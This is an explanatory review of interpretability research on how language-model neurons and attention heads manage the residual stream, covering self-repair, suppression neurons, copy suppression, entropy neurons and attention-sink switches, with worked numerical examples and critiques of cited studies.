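Models never experience ablation in training, so it is unclear why they compensate for it. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as the cause in their model because they trained it without dropout. They speculate that training may occasionally damage parts of a network, which would make backups useful. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream may hold a draft of the answer, with each layer correcting the remaining errors, so that a later layer does a job if an earlier one has not. Compensation through reduced erasure needs no such explanation, because a neuron that always opposes an earlier component's output will oppose it less when that output is smaller.

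Removing a component entirely cannot show whether later neurons respond in proportion or switch on when the component fails. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for 53% to 57% of its preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to various strengths λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the two statements, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. For most of the later neurons and other directions they tested, the contribution to the right verdict followed a straight line between −1 and 1:

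contribution = own + γ × λ

The constant "own" is the neuron's contribution when the earlier signal is absent, and γ is how strongly that signal affects the contribution. A neuron with negative γ counteracts the signal and is called a counterweight.

Of the 81 directions Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of at most 9% of each direction's range. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the right verdict's lead by 2.1 in the normal run. As they weakened the earlier signal and then reversed it well beyond its natural range, the neuron's contribution to the lead rose to +3.9, so it opposed the signal whether the signal was right or wrong.

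The link between an earlier neuron and a later one tended to be stronger when the earlier neuron's output weights lined up more closely with what the later neuron reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The measure ignores sign, so it doesn't distinguish counterweights from neurons that pass the signal on.

These results make it likely that much of the self-repair seen in MLP layers is ordinary opposition that ablation reveals. They don't show how common counterweights are, because Ahmad and colleagues only tested directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also used a single task for these four models. Moreover, opposing a verdict is closer to revising a prediction than to removing old information.

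Work on attention heads seems at first to contradict this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a well-known task in which GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads normally help write the name. Removing all three changed the right name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads, which Gong and colleagues describe as dormant, compensated. The researchers looked for heads whose removal matters much more once the three main heads are gone. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the normal run. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups.

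Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads on the same task and found that seven followed a straight line, all with a negative slope. The two findings are compatible, because a head can oppose an earlier signal and still look dormant. The backup in the table above has its own contribution of +0.7 and a slope of −0.7, so the two cancel in the normal run, and it contributes 0.7 once the signal is gone. The eraser has the same slope, but its own contribution is 0. The neurons that Rushing and Nanda found mostly went from negative to less negative, so they were closer to erasers than to backups.

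## Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens

Rushing and Nanda found erasing neurons, most of which lower the score of the correct token. Researchers have also found neurons in the first half of some models that lower the score of the current input word, and neurons in the last few layers that lower the scores of whole sets of tokens, such as years or opening brackets.

### Early neurons that write against the current token

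*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studies Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so an inactive neuron writes nothing. Voita and colleagues recorded which neurons were active on over 5 million tokens of text and code, and searched for neurons that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. A neuron qualified as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and if almost all of these activations came from tokens that activated it at least 95% of the time they occurred.

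The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. Most of them respond to several forms of one word. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers before it did not.

Voita and colleagues then used vocabulary projection to see what the detectors write. These three are from the largest model:

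| Layer | Active on | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | title, titles | holder, holders | title, titles |
| 5 | weather | patterns, conditions | weather |
| 10 | school, schools, schooling | girl, boy, district | school, schools |

These neurons raise the scores of plausible next words, such as "conditions" after "weather", and lower the scores of the tokens that triggered them. Over 80% of token detectors lower their own triggers' scores, which Voita and colleagues present as the first example they know of a mechanism specialized in removing information from the residual stream. The usual view had been that later additions gradually obscure the current token.

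If the signs were random, about half of the detectors would write against their triggers, so 80% is clearly above chance, though the pattern is not universal. The evidence also comes from the weights, as Voita and colleagues did not switch these neurons off to see whether more of the current token then remained in the stream.

"Removing information" is also too strong a description, because the "weather" neuron reduces one direction but also writes to another. Since the neuron is active almost only on "weather", a later layer could still use the direction for "conditions" and "patterns" to identify the current word as "weather".

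The neurons that remove the current token do not fit the argument from crowding very well, because they are in the first half of the model, where the fewest neurons compete for space. Many neurons there are never active. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never activated across more than 20 million tokens, and the rest were seldom active.

Larger OPT models have more token detectors, which also suggests that these neurons don't exist to save space. The stream grows from 768 dimensions in the smallest model to 9,216 in the largest, so larger models should need fewer token detectors if saving space were their purpose. This is weak evidence, since the largest model also has 64 times as many neurons as the smallest and can dedicate some of them to single words. Models with 13 billion or more parameters have many token detectors starting in the first layer.

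Unlike the other models, the OPT model with 350 million parameters has no neurons that are always silent, and its neurons do not specialize in a few tokens. It is also the only one that normalizes after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. Voita and colleagues suggest that this difference is the cause, so the finding from the other models may not apply to every architecture.

### Why a model would remove the current token

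The residual stream at "weather" starts as the embedding of "weather", which stays in the sum until something cancels it. OPT and GPT-2 use the same vectors for the embedding and the unembedding, so any leftover embedding directly raises the score of "weather" as the next token, even though a word rarely follows itself. If the vector has length 3, it gives its own token a logit of 9. It gives 2.7 to a token whose vector has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it. Ignoring normalization, the rest of the model has to make up the difference of 6.3 before it can predict that other token. It can raise the alternatives, lower the current token, or do both, as the "weather" neuron does.

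Removing the current token has a drawback, because attention heads at later positions may need the token's identity, for instance to copy a name. GPT-2 small appears to avoid this problem by keeping a second copy of that information in the first MLP layer's output. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) deleted the token embedding from the stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output, and the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Earlier work had found that later parts of GPT-2 small often rely more on the first MLP layer's output than on the embedding for the token's identity.

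The model predicts no worse without the original embedding after the first MLP layer, so from that point the embedding is a leftover in the sense of the crowding argument. But deleting it gained only 0.003, so either it does little harm or the rest of the model has learned to compensate for it. If the model does compensate, deleting the embedding would have made some of that compensation excessive, and the harm the embedding would do on its own could be larger than 0.003.

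### Finding suppression neurons from their weights

Late neurons can lower tokens that have nothing to do with the current word. To find them, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary. This gives about 50,000 numbers per neuron, and two statistics describe the shape of their distribution:

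skew = average of z³

kurtosis = average of z⁴

Here z is a token's cosine similarity minus the average over all tokens, divided by the standard deviation. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is high if a few tokens lie very far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows on which side they lie. The following made-up neurons show how the test works. Their effects are in units of the ordinary spread between tokens:

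| Neuron | Effect on the vocabulary | Skew | Kurtosis | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear token set | a bell curve | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Prediction neuron | a bell curve, but 1% of tokens at +7 | +1.7 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Suppression neuron | a bell curve, but 1% of tokens at −7 | −1.7 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Partition neuron | half of the tokens around +3, half around −3 | 0 | 1.4 | 10 |

In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a prediction neuron that raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and a suppression neuron that lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening bracket. A partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that do not, so it helps determine whether the next token starts a new word.

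The test can miss a neuron that strongly raises the scores of some tokens and strongly lowers the scores of others, because the two tails cancel in the skew. OPT's "weather" neuron may be one example. So counts of suppression neurons do not include every neuron that lowers the scores of particular tokens.

### Why they come last

Gurnee and colleagues applied the test to five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting points. In all five, prediction neurons became steadily more common after about the middle of the model, and suppression neurons suddenly became much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding vectors, so the late suppression neurons do not exist only to counter the leftover embedding that favours the current token in GPT-2.

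Part of the increase after the middle layers comes from the test, which only detects neurons that write along unembedding vectors. An early neuron may lower the scores of the same tokens through later layers, yet appear to have no clear token set. This limitation cannot explain the shift at the end, because the test detects both prediction and suppression neurons only if they write along unembedding vectors.

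The order makes sense if suppression neurons correct predictions, since a layer can only correct a prediction that an earlier layer has made. The neurons could also make corrections by raising the logits of other tokens, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Lowering the logits of all years by 1 has exactly the same effect as raising those of every other token by 1. But raising particular alternatives helps only if the model has evidence of which ones are right. If it has evidence only that a year is less likely than the residual stream implies, lowering the years' logits is the simplest way to use it.

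### When suppression neurons are active

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set whose scores they lower. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is active more often when the next token is a year. They interpret this to mean that these neurons act when such a token is plausible but not certain.

Lowering the scores of particular tokens can improve predictions even when one of those tokens is often correct. Suppose that in some contexts, earlier layers give an 80% probability that the next token is a year, while the true frequency is 60%. A neuron that lowers the logits of all year tokens by about 1 corrects the estimate to 60%. It lowers the score of the right answer in six cases out of ten, but the average loss on predicting whether a year comes next falls from 0.78 to 0.67, because a confident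 wrong prediction has a much higher loss than a hesitant right one.

The models often have several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence for an ensemble, in which each neuron makes somewhat independent errors, so their combined output is a more reliable estimate than any single neuron's.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this idea on words ending in "-ing". They took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons and trained linear classifiers to predict from their activations whether the next token would be "ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Classifiers that combined several neurons did better, and some beat the model. The comparison slightly favors the classifiers, because they only had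 to decide whether the next token was "ing", whereas the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

The result doesn't fit a strict division between neurons that manage the residual stream and neurons that detect features. A suppression neuron whose activation indicates that "-ing" is likely to follow does represent a feature, a property of the expected continuation. It is unusual because it lowers the score of the continuation it detects.

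### Residual sharpening

Lad and colleagues also proposed a broader account of what late layers do. When they deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones, the models kept between 72% and 95% of their prediction accuracy, except when the change affected the first layer or, in some models, the last. From this and other measurements, they inferred four overlapping stages:

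1. Detokenization, in which early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering, in which the model works out properties of the text but makes little progress towards a prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling, in which many neurons turn these properties into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening, in which the last layers remove "obsolete features that add noise to the prediction".

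The fourth stage would be memory management on a large scale. As evidence for this stage, Lad and colleagues report that the number of prediction neurons peaks about 85% of the way through the model and then falls, while suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of all 11 models they examined. MLP layers also write their largest outputs near the end. In Microsoft's Phi models, up to a quarter of the neurons in a layer are suppression neurons, several times the density in GPT-2 and Pythia.

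None of these measurements tracks whether a feature disappears in the last layers. Lad and colleagues suggest three possible functions for the suppression neurons: deleting features built earlier, lowering the scores of tokens that cannot come next, and calibrating confidence. Their results provide more evidence about confidence than about deletion. They converted the stream into a prediction after every layer, and in some Pythia models this prediction became less certain in the final layers, so the last stage sometimes flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it.

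The skew and kurtosis test selects these neurons for their effect on a specific set of tokens. If their main function were to clear out old features, they should mostly target old features of the text instead. Clearing could still be useful in principle at the end of a model. No later layer would benefit, but any leftover that overlaps with a token's unembedding vector changes that token's score.

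It is also unclear how universal the last stage is. Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of Pythia models but largely preserved those of GPT-2 models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer three-stage scheme in which the later layers refine the prediction and sharpening is not a separate stage. The paper studies models that run the same block of layers several times. In ordinary models that researchers had converted to this design, the block repeated the middle stages, and the layers after it handled the final stage once. This evidence comes from attention patterns, so it supports a distinct final stage but does not show what the neurons in that stage do.

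### How early these neurons form

If suppression neurons are a basic part of how a model predicts text, different training runs should produce the same ones. Gurnee and colleagues looked for universal neurons, meaning neurons whose activations closely match those of a neuron in other training runs. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, but almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

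*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tracked universal neurons during the training of five GPT-2 small models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training, to 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. In the last two of the twelve layers, over 90% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, a higher share than in layers 3 to 5.

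Many of the late universal neurons therefore probably form within the first quarter of training. Nandan and colleagues did not examine earlier checkpoints, so their results do not show when the neurons first appear. They also did not separate suppression neurons from the rest, so it remains unclear whether suppression neurons form after the prediction neurons for the same tokens, as one would expect if suppression neurons correct prediction neurons.

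Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the outputs of all universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing the outputs of all other neurons changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe if "all" is meant literally, because it would mean the model hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons.

### Copy suppression

An attention head in GPT-2 small shows in more detail how a component can lower tokens that the model already predicts. McDougall and colleagues call its behaviour copy suppression. The head is L10H7, in the second-to-last layer, and it works in three steps. Take the text "All's fair in love and":

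1. Earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has already occurred.
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", because the stream at "and" contains a prediction of "love".
3. It writes against the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers the score of "love" and leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this. For about 96% of the vocabulary, when the stream predicts a token, L10H7 matches that token more strongly than any other. For about 85%, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. Because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embeddings and predictions, the head could instead be matching earlier copies of the current word. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the prediction with the current word's representation, and the pattern was much weaker.

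The researchers then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. They kept only the part of the head's output that points against the attended token's unembedding vector, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the output distribution. It also preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss aren't allowed to cancel out. L10H7 lowers the loss on average, but raises it on almost as many tokens as it lowers it.

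McDougall and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why copy suppression heads form: to reduce overconfidence, to counter naive copying by earlier heads, or to stop the leftover embedding from predicting a repeat of the current word. L10H7 reduces overconfidence, while most other heads increase it, but this reduction could be a by-product of countering naive copying. The leftover embedding cannot be the whole reason, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which have separate embeddings and unembeddings.

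### Clearing the stream or weighing evidence

All of these components can reasonably be described as managing the residual stream. L10H7 and the late suppression neurons seem to respond to what the model has already written there, so a label based on the input text alone describes them badly. OPT's token detectors write in the direction opposite to a vector that is useful at first but later mostly interferes with predicting the next word. In GPT-2 small, deleting that vector slightly improves the predictions.

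However, any evidence against a token should lower its score. Seeing "weather" makes "weather" less likely to come next, just as seeing "San" makes "Francisco" more likely. One of OPT's token detectors fits this view particularly well. It is active on "he", "him" and "himself", but it most lowers the scores of forms of "his", which is not among its triggers. If it only removed its own input, it should lower the scores of "he" and "him" the most. Lowering the score of "his" makes grammatical sense because "his" rarely follows "he" directly.

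The evidence reading is stronger for the late components. Most of L10H7's effect on the loss comes directly through the token scores rather than through later layers that might benefit from a cleaner stream. Suppression neurons in the last layer have no later layers to help. Both would be useful even if the stream had unlimited room, because overconfident predictions would still do harm.

The early token detectors are harder to classify in OPT, which uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. A neuron that clears the embedding of "weather" from the residual stream and a neuron that lowers the score of "weather" as the next word would both write against the same vector. The two could be told apart in a model with separate embeddings and unembeddings, such as Pythia. There, a detector that clears the stream should write against the token's embedding, and one that lowers the token's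 score should write against its unembedding. If a detector wrote against neither, the test would be inconclusive, since an early neuron can also lower a score through its effect on later layers.

Changing the evidence in the text while keeping the prediction the same would help show whether a late neuron only clears the residual stream. A component that does only this should lower the predicted token's score by the same amount in both cases. The attention head L10H7 should not, because it lowers a token's score by attending to earlier occurrences of that token. If the model predicts "love" just as strongly in a text where "love" has not yet occurred, the head has no earlier "love" to attend to and changes the prediction little.

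## Neurons that adjust confidence, scale and attention

Suppression neurons can make a prediction less confident by lowering the scores of particular tokens. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, reduce confidence by shrinking every token's score. They increase the norm of the residual stream by writing in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, and the final normalization then scales down the scores. They are named after entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

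### How an entropy neuron works

Suppose a stream has two entries and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, with unembedding vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0). The second entry of the stream has no direct effect on either token's score, because both vectors have a zero there. Let the final stream be (1, 1).

1. Without the neuron, the root mean square of the stream is 1, so normalization changes nothing. The logits are 3 and 1, which gives A a probability of 88%.
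2. The entropy neuron writes (0, 6), and the stream becomes (1, 7).
3. The root mean square is now 5, and the normalized stream is (0.2, 1.4).
4. The logits are 0.6 and 0.2, which gives A a probability of 60%.

A still ranks first, since dividing all logits by the same positive number cannot change their order. But the entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two tokens. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.51 if A is the right answer, and falls from 2.13 to 0.91 if B is. The neuron helps when the model would otherwise be overconfident.

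The effect depends on what the stream already contains along the ignored direction. If the stream were (1, −7), the same neuron would turn it into (1, −1), which lowers the root mean square from 5 to 1 and makes the prediction more confident.

A neuron needs a large output to change the scale this way. To shrink all logits by 10%, a neuron that writes perpendicular to the stream has to add a vector 48% as long as the stream itself. If the stream already has a component in the neuron's output direction that is half as long as the stream, a vector 20% as long is enough. One would therefore expect entropy neurons to have large output weights or large activations, or other components to maintain part of the stream in this direction.

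### Finding neurons that write where the unembedding does not read

Researchers discovered these neurons through their large weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights probably does something useful. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked at the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium. The neuron ranked 15th, in the last layer, had the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron in the model, so it appeared to do almost nothing despite the large penalty on its weights.

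They set this neuron's activation to a range of fixed values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values sharply increased the scale that the final normalization divides by and raised the entropy of the prediction, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. A neuron one layer earlier, whose output weights have a cosine similarity of −0.886 with the first neuron's, had the opposite effect. It shortened the stream and made predictions more confident. A neuron can shorten the stream only if the stream already contains some of the direction that the neuron writes against.

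Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing an activation to a fixed value does not show how the model uses the neuron on ordinary text. They also saw that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy. The (1, −7) example shows one way this could happen.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained where these neurons write. They first measured how evenly a neuron affects the vocabulary:

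LogitVar = variance, over all tokens, of the cosine similarity between w_out and u

A LogitVar near zero means the neuron moves all logits by about the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The six neurons selected from the last layer of GPT-2 small combine a low LogitVar with large output weights.

They then applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding. This finds a set of perpendicular directions in the stream and, for each one, the factor by which the unembedding stretches it (its singular value). GPT-2 small has 768 such directions. The singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, so the model can write a great deal along the last dozen directions with very little direct effect on any score. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space. The share of a neuron's output that falls into it is:

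ρ = length of the part of w_out inside the near-null space / length of w_out

A neuron that writes only into the near-null space has ρ = 1. The near-null space has 12 of the 768 directions, so a neuron with random output weights would have a ρ of about 0.13. All six entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively into the near-null space.

If space in the stream were very scarce, as in the argument from crowding, it would be odd for training to leave a dozen directions that barely affect the scores. Earlier layers could still use these directions to pass information to one another, so they aren't necessarily wasted. But an entropy neuron in the last layer uses them only to change the stream's length. It manages the stream by adding to it, which takes up space instead of freeing it.

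### Holding normalization fixed

Writing into the near-null space does not prove that a neuron works through normalization. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss in two ways:

- For the total effect, the normalization responds to the change in the stream, as it would in an ordinary run.
- For the direct effect, the normalization keeps dividing by the number it used before the ablation.

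The share of the effect that passes through normalization is then 1 − direct effect / total effect. In the two-token example, suppose the neuron's average activation is zero and A is the right answer. Ablating the neuron returns the stream to (1, 1), and the loss changes by 0.39. If the divisor stays at 5, the logits remain at 0.6 and 0.2, and the loss doesn't change. The direct effect is zero, so the whole effect passes through normalization.

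Stolfo and colleagues ran this test on 25,600 tokens of web text. In GPT-2 small, the total and direct effects differed substantially for the six entropy neurons but did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. In some cases, an entropy neuron's direct effect was only a small fraction of its total effect. Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect pass through normalization.

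Results were similar in LLaMA-2 7B. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and Stolfo and colleagues took the bottom 40 singular directions as the near-null space. A random neuron would have a ρ of about 0.1, but a distinct group in the last layer wrote mostly into these 40 directions and affected the output largely through normalization. Ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the predictions but seldom changed the most likely token.

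Normalization accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where the selected neurons must produce much of their effect by changing the logits directly. Stolfo and colleagues found that training with dropout produces a larger near-null space, which they think may encourage entropy neurons to form, but they did not establish why the models differ.

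Direct logit attribution usually treats the normalization's scale as fixed, so it misses this mechanism and would attribute almost no effect to an entropy neuron.

### Models without normalization

A stricter test is to remove normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) started from the trained GPT-2 models and replaced each division by the stream's own standard deviation with division by a fixed number, the average standard deviation over many tokens. Replacing every normalization at once destroyed the models, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and trained the model a little further after each step. With a fixed divisor, lengthening the stream doesn't shrink anything, so the neuron in the two-token example would leave the probabilities at 88% and 12%.

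The converted models predicted most text almost as well as before. Their losses were 0.03 to 0.10 higher than those of the best version with normalization, on a sample of The Pile that excluded texts with tokens missing from the further training data. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues identified three entropy neurons by their large output weights and even effect on the logits. The same three stood out in the original model, the converted model, and a control that had the same amount of further training but kept its normalization.

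In the original model, replacing all three activations with their averages lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the converted model, it changed neither, even though the neurons still had large weights and still wrote mostly into the near-null space. This is very good evidence that the neurons depend on normalization in GPT-2 medium.

The three neurons also had a weaker effect in the control than in the original model, so some of the weakening in the converted model probably came from the further training. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this training made the near-null space slightly smaller, but they didn't confirm that this caused the weaker effect.

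GPT-2 XL, the largest model Baroni and colleagues converted, did not fit the pattern. They report that ablating its top three entropy neurons made it more confident instead of less. This is confusing, because the lower entropy in GPT-2 medium also means more confidence. They evidently mean that the effect in GPT-2 XL had the opposite sign from the effect in GPT-2 medium.

The converted models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, average entropy fell about 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53. The three neurons account for a change of a little over 3%, so their failure would explain only about a quarter of the drop. In GPT-2 small, ablating the control's top three entropy neurons gave it the same entropy as the converted model, but a gap of about 0.06 in the loss remained. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence has further causes. They mention one possible cause, that the other components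 now have to handle inputs of varying size.

These results also show how much a model depends on entropy neurons. Removing normalization from GPT-2, which disables these neurons along with everything else normalization does, raised loss by at most 0.10 on the filtered sample. On the unfiltered Pile, the increase reached 0.22 in GPT-2 large, and extreme errors on three texts raised GPT-2 XL's average loss from 2.44 to 130. Further training did not close the remaining gap, so normalization seems to bring a small but lasting benefit, and confidence control may be part of it.

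### Hedging on repeated text

On ordinary text, entropy neurons act as a hedge against confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, one of the strongest they found. They capped its activation at its average and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. The neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right but prevented large losses where the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicted with near certainty that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss.

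Repeated text is useful for studying how entropy neurons adjust confidence, since a model can predict it with great confidence. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 inputs, each made of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. In the second half of the inputs, loss and entropy fell sharply, as expected. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially, and entropy neurons changed more than any other neurons in the last layer.

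The researchers then capped each entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first half. For neuron 2378, this lowered the entropy in the second half by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the prediction much less confident. Capping two of the others slightly raised the entropy, so not every entropy neuron reduces confidence in this situation. The results were consistent on passages where the repetition occurred naturally.

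To find out what activates the neuron, Stolfo and colleagues disabled three induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Disabling the strongest head alone lowered the neuron's activation considerably. Disabling either of the others alone made little difference, but disabling all three lowered the activation nearly to its level in the first half. The neuron seems to respond to a signal from the induction heads that a repetition is under way.

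Its strongest activations might therefore suggest the label "repeated text". That label would fairly describe one thing that activates the neuron, but not the neuron's effect, which is to make the model less certain of the repetition.

### Copying from the context

If entropy neurons hold back repetition, removing them might make a model copy more. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts that make a false statement and then begin to repeat it, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". A model can answer from the context ("Japanese"), from stored knowledge ("English"), or with something else. The researchers replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average and compared the results with those from doing the same to 100 random, equally sized sets of neurons.

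The table shows the percentage of answers that changed to match the context, among those that originally matched either stored knowledge or neither source. Averages for random sets are in brackets.

| Model | All answers that changed source | From neither to context | From stored knowledge to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
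| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying and play a significant role in the balance between context and stored knowledge. The first claim has some support, because in four of the five models, removing these neurons caused more answers to switch from neither source to the context than removing random neurons did. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. Mistral-7B was the only model in which a notable share of answers switched from stored knowledge to the context, and in three models removing random neurons caused more of these switches than removing entropy neurons did. At most 1% of all answers changed source in any model.

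It is also unclear how the entropy mechanism could cause this effect. The models always output the highest-scoring token, and a neuron that only rescales the logits cannot change which token that is. The changes must come from whatever these neurons write outside the near-null space, or from the learned constant that some normalizations add after the division, which the division does not shrink. The effects were small, as expected if entropy neurons mainly change confidence. Measuring the probability of the copied answer, and not just whether it came first, would test these neurons better.

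Tighidet and colleagues also found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than most other neurons, unlike those in GPT-2. They selected neurons only by LogitVar and ρ, and a search that also required large weights could have missed these neurons. Entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B may well control scale less strongly than those in GPT-2, although the amount a neuron writes depends on its activation as well as its weights.

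### Token frequency neurons

A model can also lower its confidence by moving its predictions towards the frequencies of tokens in text generally, which are a reasonable guess when the context gives little information. Stolfo and colleagues compared the predictions of Pythia 410M with the token frequencies in its public training data. The less certain the model was, the closer its predictions came to those frequencies.

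They looked for neurons that move the logits along one particular pattern:

frequency pattern for a token = log(frequency) − average log(frequency) over the vocabulary

For three tokens with frequencies of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, this gives roughly +2.3, 0 and −2.3. A neuron that adds 0.2 times the pattern raises the common token's logit by 0.46 and lowers the rare token's logit by the same amount. To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron in the last layer, restored the logits' original component along the frequency pattern, and measured how much of the change in loss remained. Nearly all of it remained for most neurons, but much of it disappeared for a few, so those few affect the loss largely through the frequency pattern. Stolfo and colleagues call them token frequency neurons and found them in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B as well.

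One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, moves the model's predictions closer to the general token frequencies when its activation rises. Its output weights lower the scores of common tokens and raise those of rare ones, so someone who looked only at these weights might have guessed the opposite effect. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur, so predicting them less brings it closer to the true frequencies.

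Like suppression neurons, token frequency neurons change the logits directly, so they don't depend on normalization and can change the ranking of tokens. But they adjust the whole vocabulary according to token frequency, a general statistic of the language, and their output doesn't represent the topic or grammar of the current text. They are bookkeeping neurons in the sense that they correct the overall shape of the prediction, although they don't free space in the residual stream.

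### Switching attention heads off

Neurons can also control what later attention heads write. At each token, a head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens, in shares that must add up to 1. Even when a head has nothing useful to write, it has to attend to something, and many heads then attend almost entirely to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed that attending to the first token works as an off switch for a head. When the first token is always the same start marker, the head's output from attending to it is the same in every text and carries no information about the content. That output is also usually small, so the head writes less to the residual stream as it attends more to the first token. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the output from attending to the first token has a norm 19.4 times smaller than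 the average for other tokens.

A neuron can turn a head on or off by writing to the stream along a direction that affects where the head attends. The head computes a query from the stream at the current token and a key from the stream at each earlier token, then scores each earlier token by the dot product of the query and that token's key. For each head, one direction in the stream therefore raises the score of the first token. Gurnee and colleagues rated every pair of a neuron and a head by how strongly the neuron's output weights point along this direction. A high rating suggests that the neuron turns the head off, and a strongly negative one suggests that it turns the head on.

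If a head splits its attention evenly between the first token and all the others, a neuron that adds 2 to the first token's score before the softmax raises that token's share to 88% and cuts the others' total to 12%. The others keep the same shares relative to one another, but the head copies only about a quarter as much from them. Entropy neurons work similarly. In both cases, the neuron increases something that carries little information, which increases a shared denominator and shrinks everything else.

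Gurnee and colleagues tested the layer 4 neuron with the highest rating for one head in layer 5. They removed the neuron's contribution only from that head's input and only at the current token, which ruled out effects through other paths. When they removed a positive activation, the head attended less to the first token and the norm of its output increased, so the neuron had been reducing the head's output. They give five more examples, but they do not establish how common such neurons are or what makes a model switch a head off in a given text.

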